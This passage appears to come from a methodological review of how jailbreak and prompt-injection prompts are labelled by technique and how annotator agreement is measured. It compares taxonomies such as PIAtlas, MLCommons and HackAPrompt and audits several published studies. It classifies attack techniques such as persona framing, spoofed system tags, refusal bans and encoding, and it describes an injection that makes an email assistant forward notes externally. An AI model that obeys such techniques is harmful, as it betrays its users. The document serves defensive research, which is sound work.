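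Damianakis and Psounis treat it as normal for an attack to combine techniques. Their annotators look for each technique separately and record every one they find, so they never have to decide which matters most. On this view, requiring a single label creates disagreement between annotators who noticed the same techniques.

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, make a similar choice in a review of 272 papers on attacks, defences and test data. They give each attack method every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide combinations. They compare this with a scheme by Xu and colleagues that files each method under its dominant mechanism. One method, ReNeLLM, rewords a request and then places it inside code, a story or a table. Xu and colleagues file it under "strategy-based attacks", so someone searching their categories for rewording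 would not find it.

Hong and colleagues labelled methods from papers that described the procedure. Their argument about lost information applies equally to prompts, but their work does not show how consistently people can find every technique in a finished prompt.

0DIN's bug-bounty programme also uses multiple labels. *Taxonomies Tab*, a guide to the programme's vulnerability reports, explains that each report can carry one or more sets of category, strategy and technique. The programme's dashboard charts these labels, so a report with three techniques can count three times. Readers therefore need to know whether a chart counts reports or labels.

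How much the dispute matters depends on how often attacks combine techniques. Damianakis and Psounis found that the median benchmark template has two classes and three techniques. Only 38% of templates have a single class, and none has more than five. A one-label rule would seem to force labelers to choose between classes for the other 62%.

Many of those choices would be easy, however. Nearly every template contains Instruction Manipulation, the class that includes plain commands. If a template has only one other class, an annotator can reasonably treat that one as dominant. The choice is harder for the about 24% of benchmark templates that have three or more classes, since at least two of them are not Instruction Manipulation.

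That figure depends heavily on Agent Security Bench, which supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names. Essentially none of those 2,000 has more than two classes, and without them the share with at least three rises to about 41%. The share is 77% in a sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. Attackers who have to get past a defence may therefore write prompts that are especially hard to reduce to one label.

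The percentages describe injections, while the MLCommons taxonomy covers jailbreaks, so they may not carry over. They also leave out cases where more than one technique in the same class fits a prompt. Still, 482 of the benchmark templates, about one in ten, combine Social Engineering with Scenario Framing, the pairing that makes the password prompt hard to label.

Forcing annotators to choose one label discards information that later users may need. If an annotator labels the password prompt only as "role play", researchers can't use that label to study whether personas work better alongside a ban on refusing. If annotators record every label that applies, researchers can still choose a dominant one later.

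The full set of labels is harder to match exactly because annotators have to find every feature. Someone who overlooks a minor feature will disagree with someone who catches it, even if they agree about the attack as a whole. Annotators also have to decide how slight a feature can be and still count. If one label applies to nearly every prompt, as Instruction Manipulation does, agreement on it is weak evidence of their skill.

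### How PIAtlas settles the labels

Damianakis and Psounis derive their classes by holding the attacker's request fixed and asking what else the attacker could change. In their example, the attacker wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. A bare command would state the request and nothing more. Each class covers one way of departing from that bare command, and annotators check for the classes in a fixed order:

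| Step | Class | What the attacker changes | The test is met if the text... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obfuscation | How easy the text is to inspect | keeps its meaning but is encoded, reworded, translated, split up or buried in noise |
| 2 | Structural Spoofing | Where the text appears to come from | imitates trusted formatting, such as a system tag or a tool result |
| 3 | Output Coercion | The form of the response | sets a hard constraint, such as a required opening or a ban on refusing |
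| 4 | Scenario Framing | The situation | gives the model an identity, mode, game or fictional world |
| 5 | Social Engineering | The reason to comply | makes a claim in prose about the speaker or the real world |
| 6 | Instruction Manipulation | The instruction itself | gives an instruction, including a plain command |

Annotators carry out all six tests and give a prompt every class whose test it meets, so the order is not a ranking. Instruction Manipulation comes last because every injection contains an instruction. A prompt that meets none of the other tests receives this class alone.

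Annotators apply the tests to spans, the shortest stretches of text that change one of the six things. When two definitions seem to fit the same span, the annotator asks what those words change. Only Obfuscation can share a span with another class, because an attacker can encode or reword a sentence that also belongs to that class.

Boundary rules settle common difficult cases. One, already applied to the password prompt, separates authority claimed in prose from authority faked with a system tag. Others include:

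- **The assistant's words:** Faking something the assistant has already said is Structural Spoofing. Dictating what it must say next is Output Coercion.
- **Pressure:** Marking an instruction as important is Instruction Manipulation. Citing a real-world deadline is Social Engineering.
- **Language:** Asking the model to translate a text is Instruction Manipulation. Writing the request itself in another language is Obfuscation.

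Under the rules, three parts of one AgentDojo template fall into different categories. The attacker poses as the user in prose (Social Engineering), puts the message inside a tag that presents it as a notice to the model (Structural Spoofing), and asks for an extra step before the user's task (Instruction Manipulation).

The rules still leave some room for judgement. Output Coercion requires a hard constraint, so a general request for a careful or detailed answer doesn't count, but people could reasonably disagree about whether "keep it brief" is a constraint or a preference. Other rules are conventions that annotators have to learn. For example, a tag that marks a message as a notice counts as Structural Spoofing even if it doesn't name the system as its source, and someone relying on the class name alone might omit that label.

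### Comparing labels across schemes

Damianakis and Psounis compared the 44 earlier schemes with their own and found that every category describing how attack text is built fit one of their six classes. This is some evidence that the classes are broad enough, but the test was not very demanding. The Instruction Manipulation class accepts any command, so few attack categories could fail to fit. Damianakis and Psounis also did the matching themselves.

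No two of the schemes divided attacks in the same way. Only 8 of the 29 schemes in the main comparison had a category for Structural Spoofing, although Claude found that class in 76% of the LLMail-Inject sample. Annotators using one of the other 21 would have to put fake formatting under another label or leave it unlabeled.

Researchers can't pool datasets just by translating the old labels, because one old label can match several new ones. For example, "attention shifting" in Liu and colleagues' early jailbreak scheme could correspond to Output Coercion, Social Engineering, Obfuscation or Instruction Manipulation, depending on the prompt. Someone would have to reread each prompt to choose the right one.

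### The password prompt under three schemes

The password prompt combines a plain request, a fictional character, a prose claim to be the administrator and a ban on refusing. As before, the MLCommons row covers a hypothetical prompt with the same wording around a request that a model would refuse.

| Scheme | Labels that an annotator could defend | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | Cognitive hacking, refusal suppression and simple instruction | The claim to be the administrator |
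| MLCommons | Persona role play, DAN-style composite or simple override, but only one of them | The techniques that the annotator did not choose |
| PIAtlas | Persona, authority claim, refusal suppression and plain command | Which technique matters most |

HackAPrompt's ontology has no social-engineering class, so the administrator claim doesn't clearly fit any category. An annotator may leave it unlabeled or stretch an existing category to include it, and two annotators may well choose differently.

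The same annotator error can reduce agreement under PIAtlas but not under MLCommons. Suppose one annotator overlooks the ban on refusing and the other notices it. Under MLCommons, both might still choose persona role play and agree completely, but under PIAtlas, one would give three labels and the other four, so their sets would not match.

Two annotators who notice everything in the prompt can still disagree about whether the ban is a rule that the character has to follow. Their PIAtlas labels would be identical, because a ban on refusing is Output Coercion in either case. Under MLCommons, one might choose persona role play and the other a DAN-style composite. The taxonomy groups those composites with direct overrides, so the second choice would put the prompt in a category with a much lower published success rate.

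## How agreement is measured

Researchers who publish labelled prompts often report annotator agreement as a single number. To calculate it, they have to decide what counts as a match and how much agreement to expect by chance. Two teams that make different choices can report very different numbers for the same labels.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement, or Po, is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. It is hard to compare between studies because it depends on the number of categories. Annotators who choose at random agree on half the items if there are two categories, but on only a third if there are three. Raw agreement also rises when one category is very common. If two annotators each call 95% of prompts "role play" without reading them, they will agree on about 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²). *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein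 and Poesio, 2008) surveys the measures that build on raw agreement.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement the annotators achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number.

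In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two annotators sort 100 utterances from conversations into statements and requests for information.

| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Annotators A and B gave the same label to 70 of 100 utterances (20 "statement" and 50 the other label), so their observed agreement, Po, is 0.70. A chose "statement" 30% of the time and B chose it 40% of the time. If both had guessed at those rates, they would be expected to agree on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the utterances. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved, which here is (0.70 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54) = 0.35, or about a third.

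The calculation assumes that two annotators label the same items independently and give each item exactly one category. It also assumes that each annotator, if guessing, would use each category as often as they actually did.

### Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. For each item, researchers calculate the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two of three annotators choose "role play" and the third chooses "encoding", one pair in three agrees, so the item scores 0.33. The observed agreement, Po, is the average of these scores. To find Pe, the agreement expected by chance, researchers pool everyone's labels, square each category's share of the pool and add the squares. The standard formula requires one category per label and the same number of labels for every item.

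Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends William Scott's pi, a measure for two annotators, rather than Cohen's kappa. Scott and Fleiss pooled the annotators' labels to estimate chance agreement, while Cohen used each annotator's own distribution of labels. Artstein and Poesio explain that pooling estimates how well any two annotators from the same population would agree, whereas Cohen's version measures agreement between the particular people who did the labeling. They recommend pooling for the usual case, in which several people label a small sample and one person labels each of the remaining items. The two methods usually give similar results, and the difference shrinks with more annotators.

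Krippendorff's alpha also pools the labels, but researchers calculate it from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do ÷ De

Do is the average distance between labels that different annotators gave to the same item. De is the average distance between any two labels in the pool, regardless of item. In the simplest version, the distance is 0 for identical labels and 1 for different ones. Alpha then nearly equals Fleiss' kappa, differing by a correction for small samples. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when there are two annotators and no missing labels, but alpha's pooled calculation gives a slightly different result. For the 100 utterances, alpha is 0.344, Scott's pi is 0.341 and Cohen's kappa is 0.348.

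Alpha can include items that are missing some labels, and it lets researchers count some disagreements as less serious than others. In the MLCommons scheme, for instance, persona role play and simple override belong to the same family, so a researcher might set the distance between them at 0.5 and the distance from either to Base64 encoding at 1. These distances depend on the researcher's judgement about which confusions matter, and they change the result.

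### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often compare their results with fixed cut-offs from two fields. In medical research, the best-known scale is Landis and Koch's, from 1977. On this scale, values up to 0.2 count as slight agreement, up to 0.4 as fair, up to 0.6 as moderate, up to 0.8 as substantial and anything higher as almost perfect.

Content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, has a stricter convention. In 1980 Klaus Krippendorff suggested treating values above 0.8 as good and those between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Jean Carletta's 1996 paper *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* urged computational linguists to adopt the methods of content analysis, and many also adopted these cut-offs. A kappa of 0.7 therefore supports only tentative conclusions under this convention, even though it counts as "substantial" under the other.

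Researchers can't determine from either scale how many wrong labels their study can tolerate. Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff's lower limit was originally "highly tentative and cautious", and that by 2004 he considered even 0.8 a low standard. In their own work, they found that only values above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality, but they doubt that a single cut-off suits every purpose. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, likewise argues that the agreement a project needs depends on how people will use its labels. Labels good enough to show which techniques are common in a dataset may be too unreliable for comparing two techniques with similar success rates.

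Showing that agreement is better than chance also isn't enough. Cohen considered that trivial, because people who have read the same instructions should do much better than guessing. A confidence interval is more useful because it shows how much the result might change with a different sample of prompts.

### When nearly every prompt has the label

Kappa can change sharply with a single label if a category is very common or very rare. In the PIAtlas comparison between Claude's labels and the first author's, Claude found Instruction Manipulation in 293 of the 300 templates and the author found it in 294. They disagreed about one template. The second column below shows the result if each had found it in 293 templates and they had disagreed about two, one in each direction.

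| | PIAtlas | One disagreement in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Both found the class | 293 | 292 |
| Only the author found it | 1 | 1 |
| Only Claude found it | 0 | 1 |
| Neither found it | 6 | 6 |
| Raw agreement (Po) | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Expected agreement (Pe) | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.92 | 0.85 |

For the PIAtlas column,

Pe = (293 × 294 + 7 × 6) ÷ 300² = 0.9576

kappa = (0.9967 − 0.9576) ÷ (1 − 0.9576) = 0.92

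Chance alone would produce almost 96% agreement, so each disagreement has a large effect on kappa. One disagreement lowers raw agreement by a third of a percentage point but lowers kappa by about 0.08. If the class had appeared in half the templates, a disagreement would have lowered kappa by less than 0.01. Damianakis and Psounis warn that this kappa is sensitive to a few disagreements.

The effect can be much larger. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who gave the same yes-or-no rating to 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. The shared answer was "yes" for 52 of those 53 eyes, and kappa was only 0.18. In the paper's rearranged version of the data, the shared answers were 27 "yes" and 26 "no", and kappa rose to 0.77 with the same raw agreement.

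Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, kappa can mislead once one of two outcomes makes up more than 60% of cases, and researchers should then use Gwet's AC1 instead. Artstein and Poesio defend kappa's behaviour because annotators can agree often without distinguishing anything if almost every item belongs to one category. They argue that the real test is agreement on the rare cases.

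An annotator who gave Instruction Manipulation to all 300 templates without reading them would agree with the author on 294, or 98%, but kappa would be 0. For a yes-or-no label, the expected agreement in AC1 is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the annotators gave the label. Here q is 0.99, so the expected agreement is about 0.02 and AC1 is about 0.98, which would make this annotator look excellent.

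That is a reason to prefer kappa if the question is whether annotators can tell which prompts lack the class. But the careless annotator's labels would still be 98% correct by the author's standard, which may be accurate enough to estimate how common the class is. Readers can answer both questions from the counts in the table, which also show that the kappa of 0.92 depends on only seven templates that either Claude or the author judged to lack the class.

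The problem affects rare techniques in the same way, because swapping "present" and "absent" doesn't change kappa. In a scheme with 34 techniques, most will be absent from most prompts, so annotators can reach very high raw agreement on a rare technique even if they seldom find it in the same prompts.

### Comparing sets of labels

Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa do not apply directly to multi-label schemes, because both require annotators to choose one category per item. Researchers have to decide how much agreement to count when two annotators' sets of labels partly overlap.

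Suppose two annotators label a prompt that assigns the model a character, cancels its earlier instructions and forbids it to refuse. One records {persona, override, refusal ban}, while the other overlooks the ban and records {persona, override}.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The sets are not identical | 0 |
| MASI similarity | 2/3 × 2/3 | 0.44 |
| Jaccard index | 2 shared labels ÷ 3 different labels in total | 0.67 |
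| F1 | 2 × 2 shared labels ÷ (2 + 3) labels given | 0.80 |
| Separate yes-or-no decisions | 33 of 34 techniques | 0.97 |

F1 is higher than the Jaccard index because it counts each shared label twice, once for each annotator. It is also the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the longer set is the reference, every label in the shorter set is correct (precision 1) and the shorter set contains two of the three correct labels (recall 2/3), so F1 is 0.80. F1 is the same if the shorter set is the reference.

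MASI (Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items) multiplies the Jaccard index by a factor that is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. The reasoning is that leaving out a label is a less serious disagreement than choosing a different one. In this example, the longer set contains the shorter one, so the Jaccard index of 2/3 is multiplied by 2/3, giving a similarity of 4/9, or 0.44.

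Even scores that are both called MASI may be calculated differently. Artstein and Poesio give a version that multiplies distances instead of similarities. Both distances here are 1/3, so their formula gives a distance of 1/9 and a similarity of 0.89, twice the figure in the table.

The last row of the table assumes a scheme with 34 techniques, as in PIAtlas. The annotators agree that two techniques are present and 31 are absent, and disagree about one. Adding techniques that neither annotator would use would push the agreement figure closer to 1, even though the annotators' work would be no better.

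Readers can't put these results on a common scale afterwards, because the measures can rank the same cases differently. Higher values mean better agreement on both the Jaccard index and MASI. If one annotator chooses {persona, override, encoding} and another chooses {persona, override, urgency}, the Jaccard index is 0.50 and MASI is 0.17. If they instead choose {persona} and {persona, override, encoding}, the Jaccard index falls to 0.33 but MASI rises to 0.22.

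Researchers also average scores in different ways. Some calculate a score for each prompt and take the mean, which gives every prompt equal weight. Others add up the matching and missing labels across all prompts and calculate one score, called micro-F1, which gives more weight to prompts with many labels. For the 300 PIAtlas templates, the technique labels with the 56% exact match mentioned earlier have a micro-F1 of 0.92.

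None of these figures corrects for chance. Researchers can correct for it with Krippendorff's alpha, using a distance between sets of labels such as 1 minus the Jaccard index or 1 minus MASI. The result depends on which distance they choose. When Artstein and Poesio asked 18 people to mark which phrases in a dialogue referred to the same thing, alpha was 0.64 with the Jaccard distance and 0.69 with a distance based on F1.

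In another of their studies, people marked the passage that a word such as "that" referred back to. Comparing the words in the marked passages gave an alpha between 0.45 and 0.55. Comparing where the passages began in the whole dialogue gave 0.998, because everyone had marked something close to the referring word. Comparing where the passages ended, measured from that word, gave 0.122. The customary thresholds are little help when alpha can vary this much for the same annotations.

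Researchers can also treat every category as a separate yes-or-no question. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, calculate Po and Pe for each category and combine them:

kappa = sum of (Po − Pe) over all categories ÷ sum of (1 − Pe) over all categories

The combined formula avoids a problem with averaging separate kappas. If no annotator ever uses a category, Po and Pe are both 1, and its kappa is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. In the combined formula, that category adds 0 to both sums, so unused categories can't inflate the score as they do in the last row of the table. The combined score can still be high when annotators agree poorly on one category, so readers also need the results for each category.

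### Why agreement is not accuracy

Low agreement limits how accurate the labels can be. If each prompt has exactly one right label, two annotators can both be right when they agree, but at most one can be right when they disagree. Therefore,

highest possible average accuracy = (1 + Po) ÷ 2

Two annotators who agree on 80% of prompts can be at most 90% accurate on average. High agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because both annotators may make the same mistakes. Artstein and Poesio compare this to two witnesses who share a prejudice and give the same wrong account.

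Two annotators who both forget the PIAtlas convention on notice tags would leave out Structural Spoofing and agree perfectly, but both would be wrong under the codebook. If the codebook defines a technique poorly, annotators could follow it correctly and still fail to identify what the researchers wanted to study.

Agreement also depends on how the annotators worked. Krippendorff recommends at least three annotators, chosen by stated criteria, who work independently and follow instructions fixed in advance. If annotators discuss difficult prompts before anyone calculates agreement, the score partly measures how well they compromise. Discussion can improve the final labels, but researchers have to save the original ones first and calculate agreement from those. James notes that time pressure can also inflate agreement because hurried people tend to make superficial judgements. Two hurried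 annotators might both label a prompt "role play" as soon as they see a character and never reach the encoded text further down.

Agreement with a codebook's author is different from agreement between independent readers. The author knows what each category was meant to capture and may apply unwritten rules, which close colleagues may also know. Another team working only from the written codebook might not reproduce their labels. The kappa of 0.92 for Instruction Manipulation measures agreement with an author, since it compares Claude's labels with those of one of the scheme's designers.

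Artstein and Poesio think expert annotators are often the only practical choice for complicated judgements, and still recommend measuring agreement among them. The result then applies to people with similar training, so researchers should not assume that newcomers would agree as closely.

### Careless errors and real ambiguity

Careless errors and disagreements over borderline cases lower kappa in the same way. For example, an annotator may miss a line of encoded text, or two careful annotators may disagree about whether "keep it brief" counts as Output Coercion.

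Researchers can begin to separate slips from ambiguity by returning disputed prompts to the annotators some time later, without their earlier answers. People usually correct a slip when they read the prompt again. If both annotators repeat their original labels and can point to words in the codebook that support them, the prompt or the codebook is probably ambiguous. Repetition alone is weaker evidence, because someone who has misunderstood a rule will apply it wrongly every time.

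The pattern of disagreement matters as well as the amount. Artstein and Poesio discuss simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta of how well machine-learning programs learn from imperfect labels. The programs could cope with very noisy labels if the disagreements had no pattern, but struggled with highly consistent labels if the few disagreements were systematic, because a program can learn an annotator's habit as if it were part of the task. An annotator who always labels a human's claim to a role as "persona" could cause this problem even if such prompts are uncommon.

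Some researchers argue that stable disagreement among annotators is useful information, which projects lose when they settle on one label. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty made this case in 2015, rejecting the assumption that every item has a single correct interpretation. Barbara Plank argued in 2022 for studying and using variation in human labels. James summarizes related work that keeps the full distribution of answers. If six of ten annotators call a prompt "role play" and four call it "direct override", the dataset records 0.6 for the first label and 0.4 for the second.

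Such a split can be more useful than a majority label because it might lead researchers to a prompt that combines two techniques, or to a definition that needs rewriting. But it could also come from four people who were not paying attention. To treat the split as a property of the prompt, researchers would need evidence that it is stable, such as a similar result from ten other annotators.

Researchers who keep the full distribution of labels still need a counting rule to calculate success rates for each technique. Suppose annotators split 6–4 between role play and direct override on a prompt that succeeds against a model. Under a majority rule, the prompt counts as one successful attempt for role play and none for direct override. Fractional counting adds 0.6 of an attempt and 0.6 of a success to role play, and 0.4 of each to direct override. A researcher could also count the prompt in full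 under both. Each rule is defensible, but they can produce different rates from the same annotations. Keeping the distribution lets other people recalculate the rates under another rule.

Artstein and Poesio add that annotators are the measuring instruments in this kind of research. Unless they reach an acceptable level of agreement, researchers have little evidence that a category describes anything outside one person's judgement. Annotators may still disagree in interesting ways about some prompts, but they must be able to apply the category consistently to clear cases.

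Researchers who label dialogue faced a similar conflict between detail and agreement. An answer to a question can both state a fact and show that the speaker understood the question. The DAMSL scheme let annotators record both functions. In an early test, its chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.76 for answers to 0.15 for commitments to future action. Many researchers went back to schemes with one tag per utterance, and a 42-tag scheme of this kind reached 0.80. The studies used different texts and instructions, so the change to single tags may not explain the whole improvement. A later project let annotators assign several tags again, but it matched the single-tag scheme's reliability only after merging its tags into five broad groups.

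## What annotation studies of jailbreaks and prompt injections found

Researchers have sorted jailbreaks by technique since early 2023, but they have rarely measured whether two people give the same prompt the same technique label. When a paper on jailbreaks or injections reports annotator agreement, it is usually agreement on a different label, such as whether the attack worked or what the attacker wanted.

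### Hand-coded collections from 2023 and 2024

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, sorted 78 prompts from a website where people shared jailbreaks. Three of the researchers coded the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an existing online guide. They met to resolve their differences, merged some patterns, added others and sorted every prompt again. They then compared their results a second time and agreed on ten patterns, grouped into three types. A prompt could have more than one pattern.

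The description of the coding gives no agreement figure, so readers can't tell whether the three annotators mostly chose the same patterns before discussing them or disagreed on half the prompts. Raw agreement on the three types would have meant little anyway, because 76 of the 78 prompts (about 97%) were "pretending", the type that changes the setting of a request, for example by turning it into a game.

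Rao and colleagues got their technique labels differently, by choosing the technique before they had the finished prompt. They put together 55 jailbreaks to cover the techniques in their own taxonomy, then combined 37 of these with 100 different user inputs each to produce 3,700 test cases. The labels are therefore explicit, and there was no disagreement between readers to settle. The 3,700 cases contain only 37 distinct attacks, so checking the technique labels would take 37 decisions.

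Rao and colleagues did use annotators to judge the models' outputs. For a sample of 800 attacks on four models, two people independently recorded whether the output had departed from the application's task and whether the attacker had got what they wanted. A third person settled disagreements. All three were computer science graduate students with training in language processing, and kappa was 0.6 over both questions. Some of the disagreement came from partial failures, such as a model that did part of its translation before obeying the attacker. Two automatic tests, a simple program and a GPT-4 prompt, agreed with each other much less. They gave the same verdict on 61% of 33,705 outputs, which works out to a kappa of 0.20.

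Of these early collections, only the third, *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu and colleagues, 2024), reports how well coders agreed on technique. Three researchers read 448 prompts from forums, code repositories and chat channels. Each drafted categories independently, and the team revised them until they agreed on a single codebook. Two coders then applied it and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.873.

| Category | What the prompt does | Prompts |
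|---|---|---|
| Virtual AI simulation | Asks the model to act as another AI with other powers or rules | 218 |
| Role play | Assigns a persona or a fictional situation | 141 |
| Structured response | Dictates the form of the answer, such as code or a set opening | 42 |
| Hybrid strategies | Combines several of the above | 37 |
| Disguised intent | Presents the request as research or a joke | 10 |

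The kappa of 0.873 is high by any of the usual standards, but it is hard to interpret. Four of the five categories divide into narrower patterns, ten in all, and Yu and colleagues don't say whether they calculated kappa for the categories or the patterns. They also don't say whether the coders had helped write the codebook, or how the two coders resolved their disagreements.

If the kappa describes the five categories and both coders used each one about as often as the table shows, the agreement expected by chance is 0.35, and a kappa of 0.873 corresponds to raw agreement of about 92%. The coders would then have disagreed on about 37 of the 448 prompts. The hybrid category contains about the same number of prompts, so the coders could have disagreed on most of the prompts that combine techniques and still reached this kappa. Separate agreement figures for each category would have shown whether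 they did.

The selection of prompts also raised agreement. Yu and colleagues kept every variant of famous prompts such as "Do Anything Now", and two coders who agree on one version will probably agree on the next. They excluded prompts that don't read naturally, such as the odd strings that automated searches often produce, and prompts that forum users had voted down. The result applies to popular, readable jailbreaks from the early days of chatbots.

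The hybrid category held only 8% of the prompts, whereas 62% of the benchmark injections in PIAtlas had more than one class. The shares could differ because the two collections contain different kinds of attack, but the schemes also set different thresholds. A coder using this codebook has to decide whether a second technique is prominent enough to make a prompt a hybrid, so one coder might label the password prompt "role play" and another "hybrid strategies".

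### Later studies with several annotators

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 report how well people agreed on technique when they labelled jailbreaks or injections independently. Among recent studies, *PsychJail* (2026) comes closest. Three people judged whether 300 turns from attack conversations carried out the persuasion tactic declared for them, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.74, which is high enough for tentative conclusions by the convention in content analysis. But the annotators were checking a tactic that had already been named, which is easier than choosing one from a long list, because a reader may well accept a named tactic that they would never have thought of themselves.

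Other recent projects relied on human labels without testing them this way, or tested them on another question. Chang and colleagues did not report how often people agreed on the reference labels. The per-technique success rates in *Guarding the Guardrails* come from 1,364 conversations annotated by hand.

Agreement between people is much better documented for the results of attacks than for the techniques behind them. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections against AI agents, annotators decided whether the agent had complied, had recognized and refused the injection, or was unaffected. Huang and colleagues asked whether a response answered the harmful request. For *Conf-Guard* (2026), a system that detects jailbreaks spread over several turns, annotators marked each turn as jailbreak or benign, a label that describes the prompt but not its technique.

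| Study | What people judged | Annotators | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *INFUSE* | The agent's reaction | 3 | 219 items | Cohen's kappa 0.85 |
| Huang and colleagues | The model's response | 3 | 100 responses | Fleiss' kappa 0.86 |
| Rao and colleagues | The output and the attacker's success | 2 | 800 attacks | Kappa 0.6 |
| *Conf-Guard* | Jailbreak or benign turn | 3 | 10% of the jailbreak conversations in three datasets | All three agreed on 90.4% of turns |

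The last figure isn't corrected for chance, so it can't be compared directly with the kappas. It is also stricter than ordinary raw agreement, because a turn counts as a disagreement if even one annotator dissents. With two possible labels, one pair of annotators still agrees on each of those turns, so average agreement between pairs would be about 94%.

Agreement may have been higher for *INFUSE* than for Rao and colleagues partly because their codebooks treated partial compliance differently. Annotators for *INFUSE* had to count an agent as complying if the injection changed its behaviour at all, "even partially or unsuccessfully". Rao and colleagues offered "partially misaligned" as a separate choice and found that people differed over partial cases. The two studies also used different models, tasks and annotators, so the codebooks may not explain the whole gap.

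Good agreement about outcomes doesn't show that people would agree about technique. The *INFUSE* annotators chose one of three mutually exclusive labels, and they could see what the agent had done. Someone labelling technique may have to choose among dozens of categories, any number of which may apply.

### An audit of labels for the attacker's goal

In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) compared labels from language models with the judgement of two human experts. The labels describe goals, such as writing malware, cracking a password or recording someone's keystrokes. Six open-weight models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, each assigned one of 14 categories to a plain harmful request, and the researchers kept the majority label. They then combined 125 requests with 912 sets of jailbreak tactics. Each jailbreak kept its request's label, whatever tactics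 it used.

The audit is therefore only indirect evidence about technique labels. In this scheme, "social engineering" means that the attacker wants help deceiving a victim, whereas in PIAtlas it means that the attacker tries to persuade the model. The dataset also records tactics, which another language model extracted, but the experts did not check them.

The audit sample had 300 prompts. For half of them, at least five of the six models had agreed on the label, and for the other half only three had. The two experts chose the same category for 72.6% of the prompts.

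| Category | The experts agreed with each other | Where they agreed, the models' majority matched them | Fleiss' kappa among the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 100% | 100% | 0.58 |
| Keylogging | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Privilege escalation | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| USB-based attack | 97.2% | 0% | 0.65 |
| Password cracking | 95.2% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Backdoor implantation | 95.0% | 100% | 0.80 |
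| Exploit kit delivery | 86.7% | 35.9% | 0.48 |
| Denial of service | 80.0% | 86.1% | 0.75 |
| Phishing | 70.5% | 100% | 0.68 |
| Malware | 55.6% | 88.0% | 0.37 |
| Remote code execution | 36.4% | 25.0% | 0.65 |
| Social engineering | 29.5% | 38.5% | 0.60 |

Hossain and colleagues explain the spread by saying that narrow technical categories are easy to recognize, while broad ones overlap. The experts' agreement fits this explanation fairly well, except for remote code execution, but the models' results fit it less well. USB-based attack is a narrow category, and the experts nearly always agreed on it. The models agreed with each other on it reasonably often, but their majority label never matched either expert's.

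These percentages are less precise than they look. A figure of 70.5% requires at least 44 prompts (31 of 44), and the same calculation for the other rows brings the table's minimum total to 325. Either some prompts appear in more than one row, or the sample was larger than 300.

A bigger problem with the kappas is that some may be based on a single request. For backdoor implantation, the models gave the majority label 83% of the time, or five votes in six. If one request received five votes for this category and no other request received any, 5 pairs of models would disagree about it. About 25 would disagree by chance, so kappa would be 1 − 5/25 = 0.80, which is the published value. Password cracking has the same figures. One request with four votes would give 0.60, the value for privilege escalation. The audit must contain at least 20 backdoor prompts for a figure of 95.0% to be possible,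 but these may all be versions of very few requests, which would help explain why so many rows are at 0% or 100%.

Hossain and colleagues also report a near-zero overall Fleiss' kappa (0.053), but it should not count as evidence that the models disagreed. Under the standard formula, the overall value is a weighted average of the values for all the categories, so it could hardly be so far below every value in the table unless agreement was terrible for prompts in the leftover "other" category. The researchers describe a "binary formulation" that records each vote as agreeing or disagreeing with the majority, which can make kappa low even when the models agree strongly about categories. Suppose that, for each request, five of the six models chose the same category. Two thirds of the pairs of converted votes would match, but the expected agreement would be 72%, so kappa would be −0.2.

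### Is the models' majority a reliable proxy for experts?

The majority label matched one expert on 54.2% of the prompts and the other on 64.8%. Where the experts agreed with each other, it matched them on 71.1%. Hossain and colleagues conclude from this that "unanimous LLM consensus is a reliable proxy for human expert judgment".

The 71.1% doesn't test that claim, because it comes from prompts on which the experts agreed, regardless of how the models voted. To test unanimous models, the researchers could have taken the prompts in their sample with six votes out of six and calculated how often the experts chose the same label. Prompts with only three votes out of six, which made up half of the sample, are irrelevant to how well unanimous models perform.

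Some rise from the individual match rates to 71.1% was also to be expected. When two experts choose different labels, the models' label can match at most one of them, so the average match rate on those prompts can't exceed 50%. Leaving those prompts out will usually make the models look better. The published figures are enough to reconstruct what happened across the whole sample:

| Outcome | Share of prompts |
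|---|---|
| The experts agreed and the models' label matched | 51.6% |
| The experts agreed and the models' label was different | 21.0% |
| The experts disagreed and the models' label matched the first expert | 2.6% |
| The experts disagreed and the models' label matched the second expert | 13.2% |
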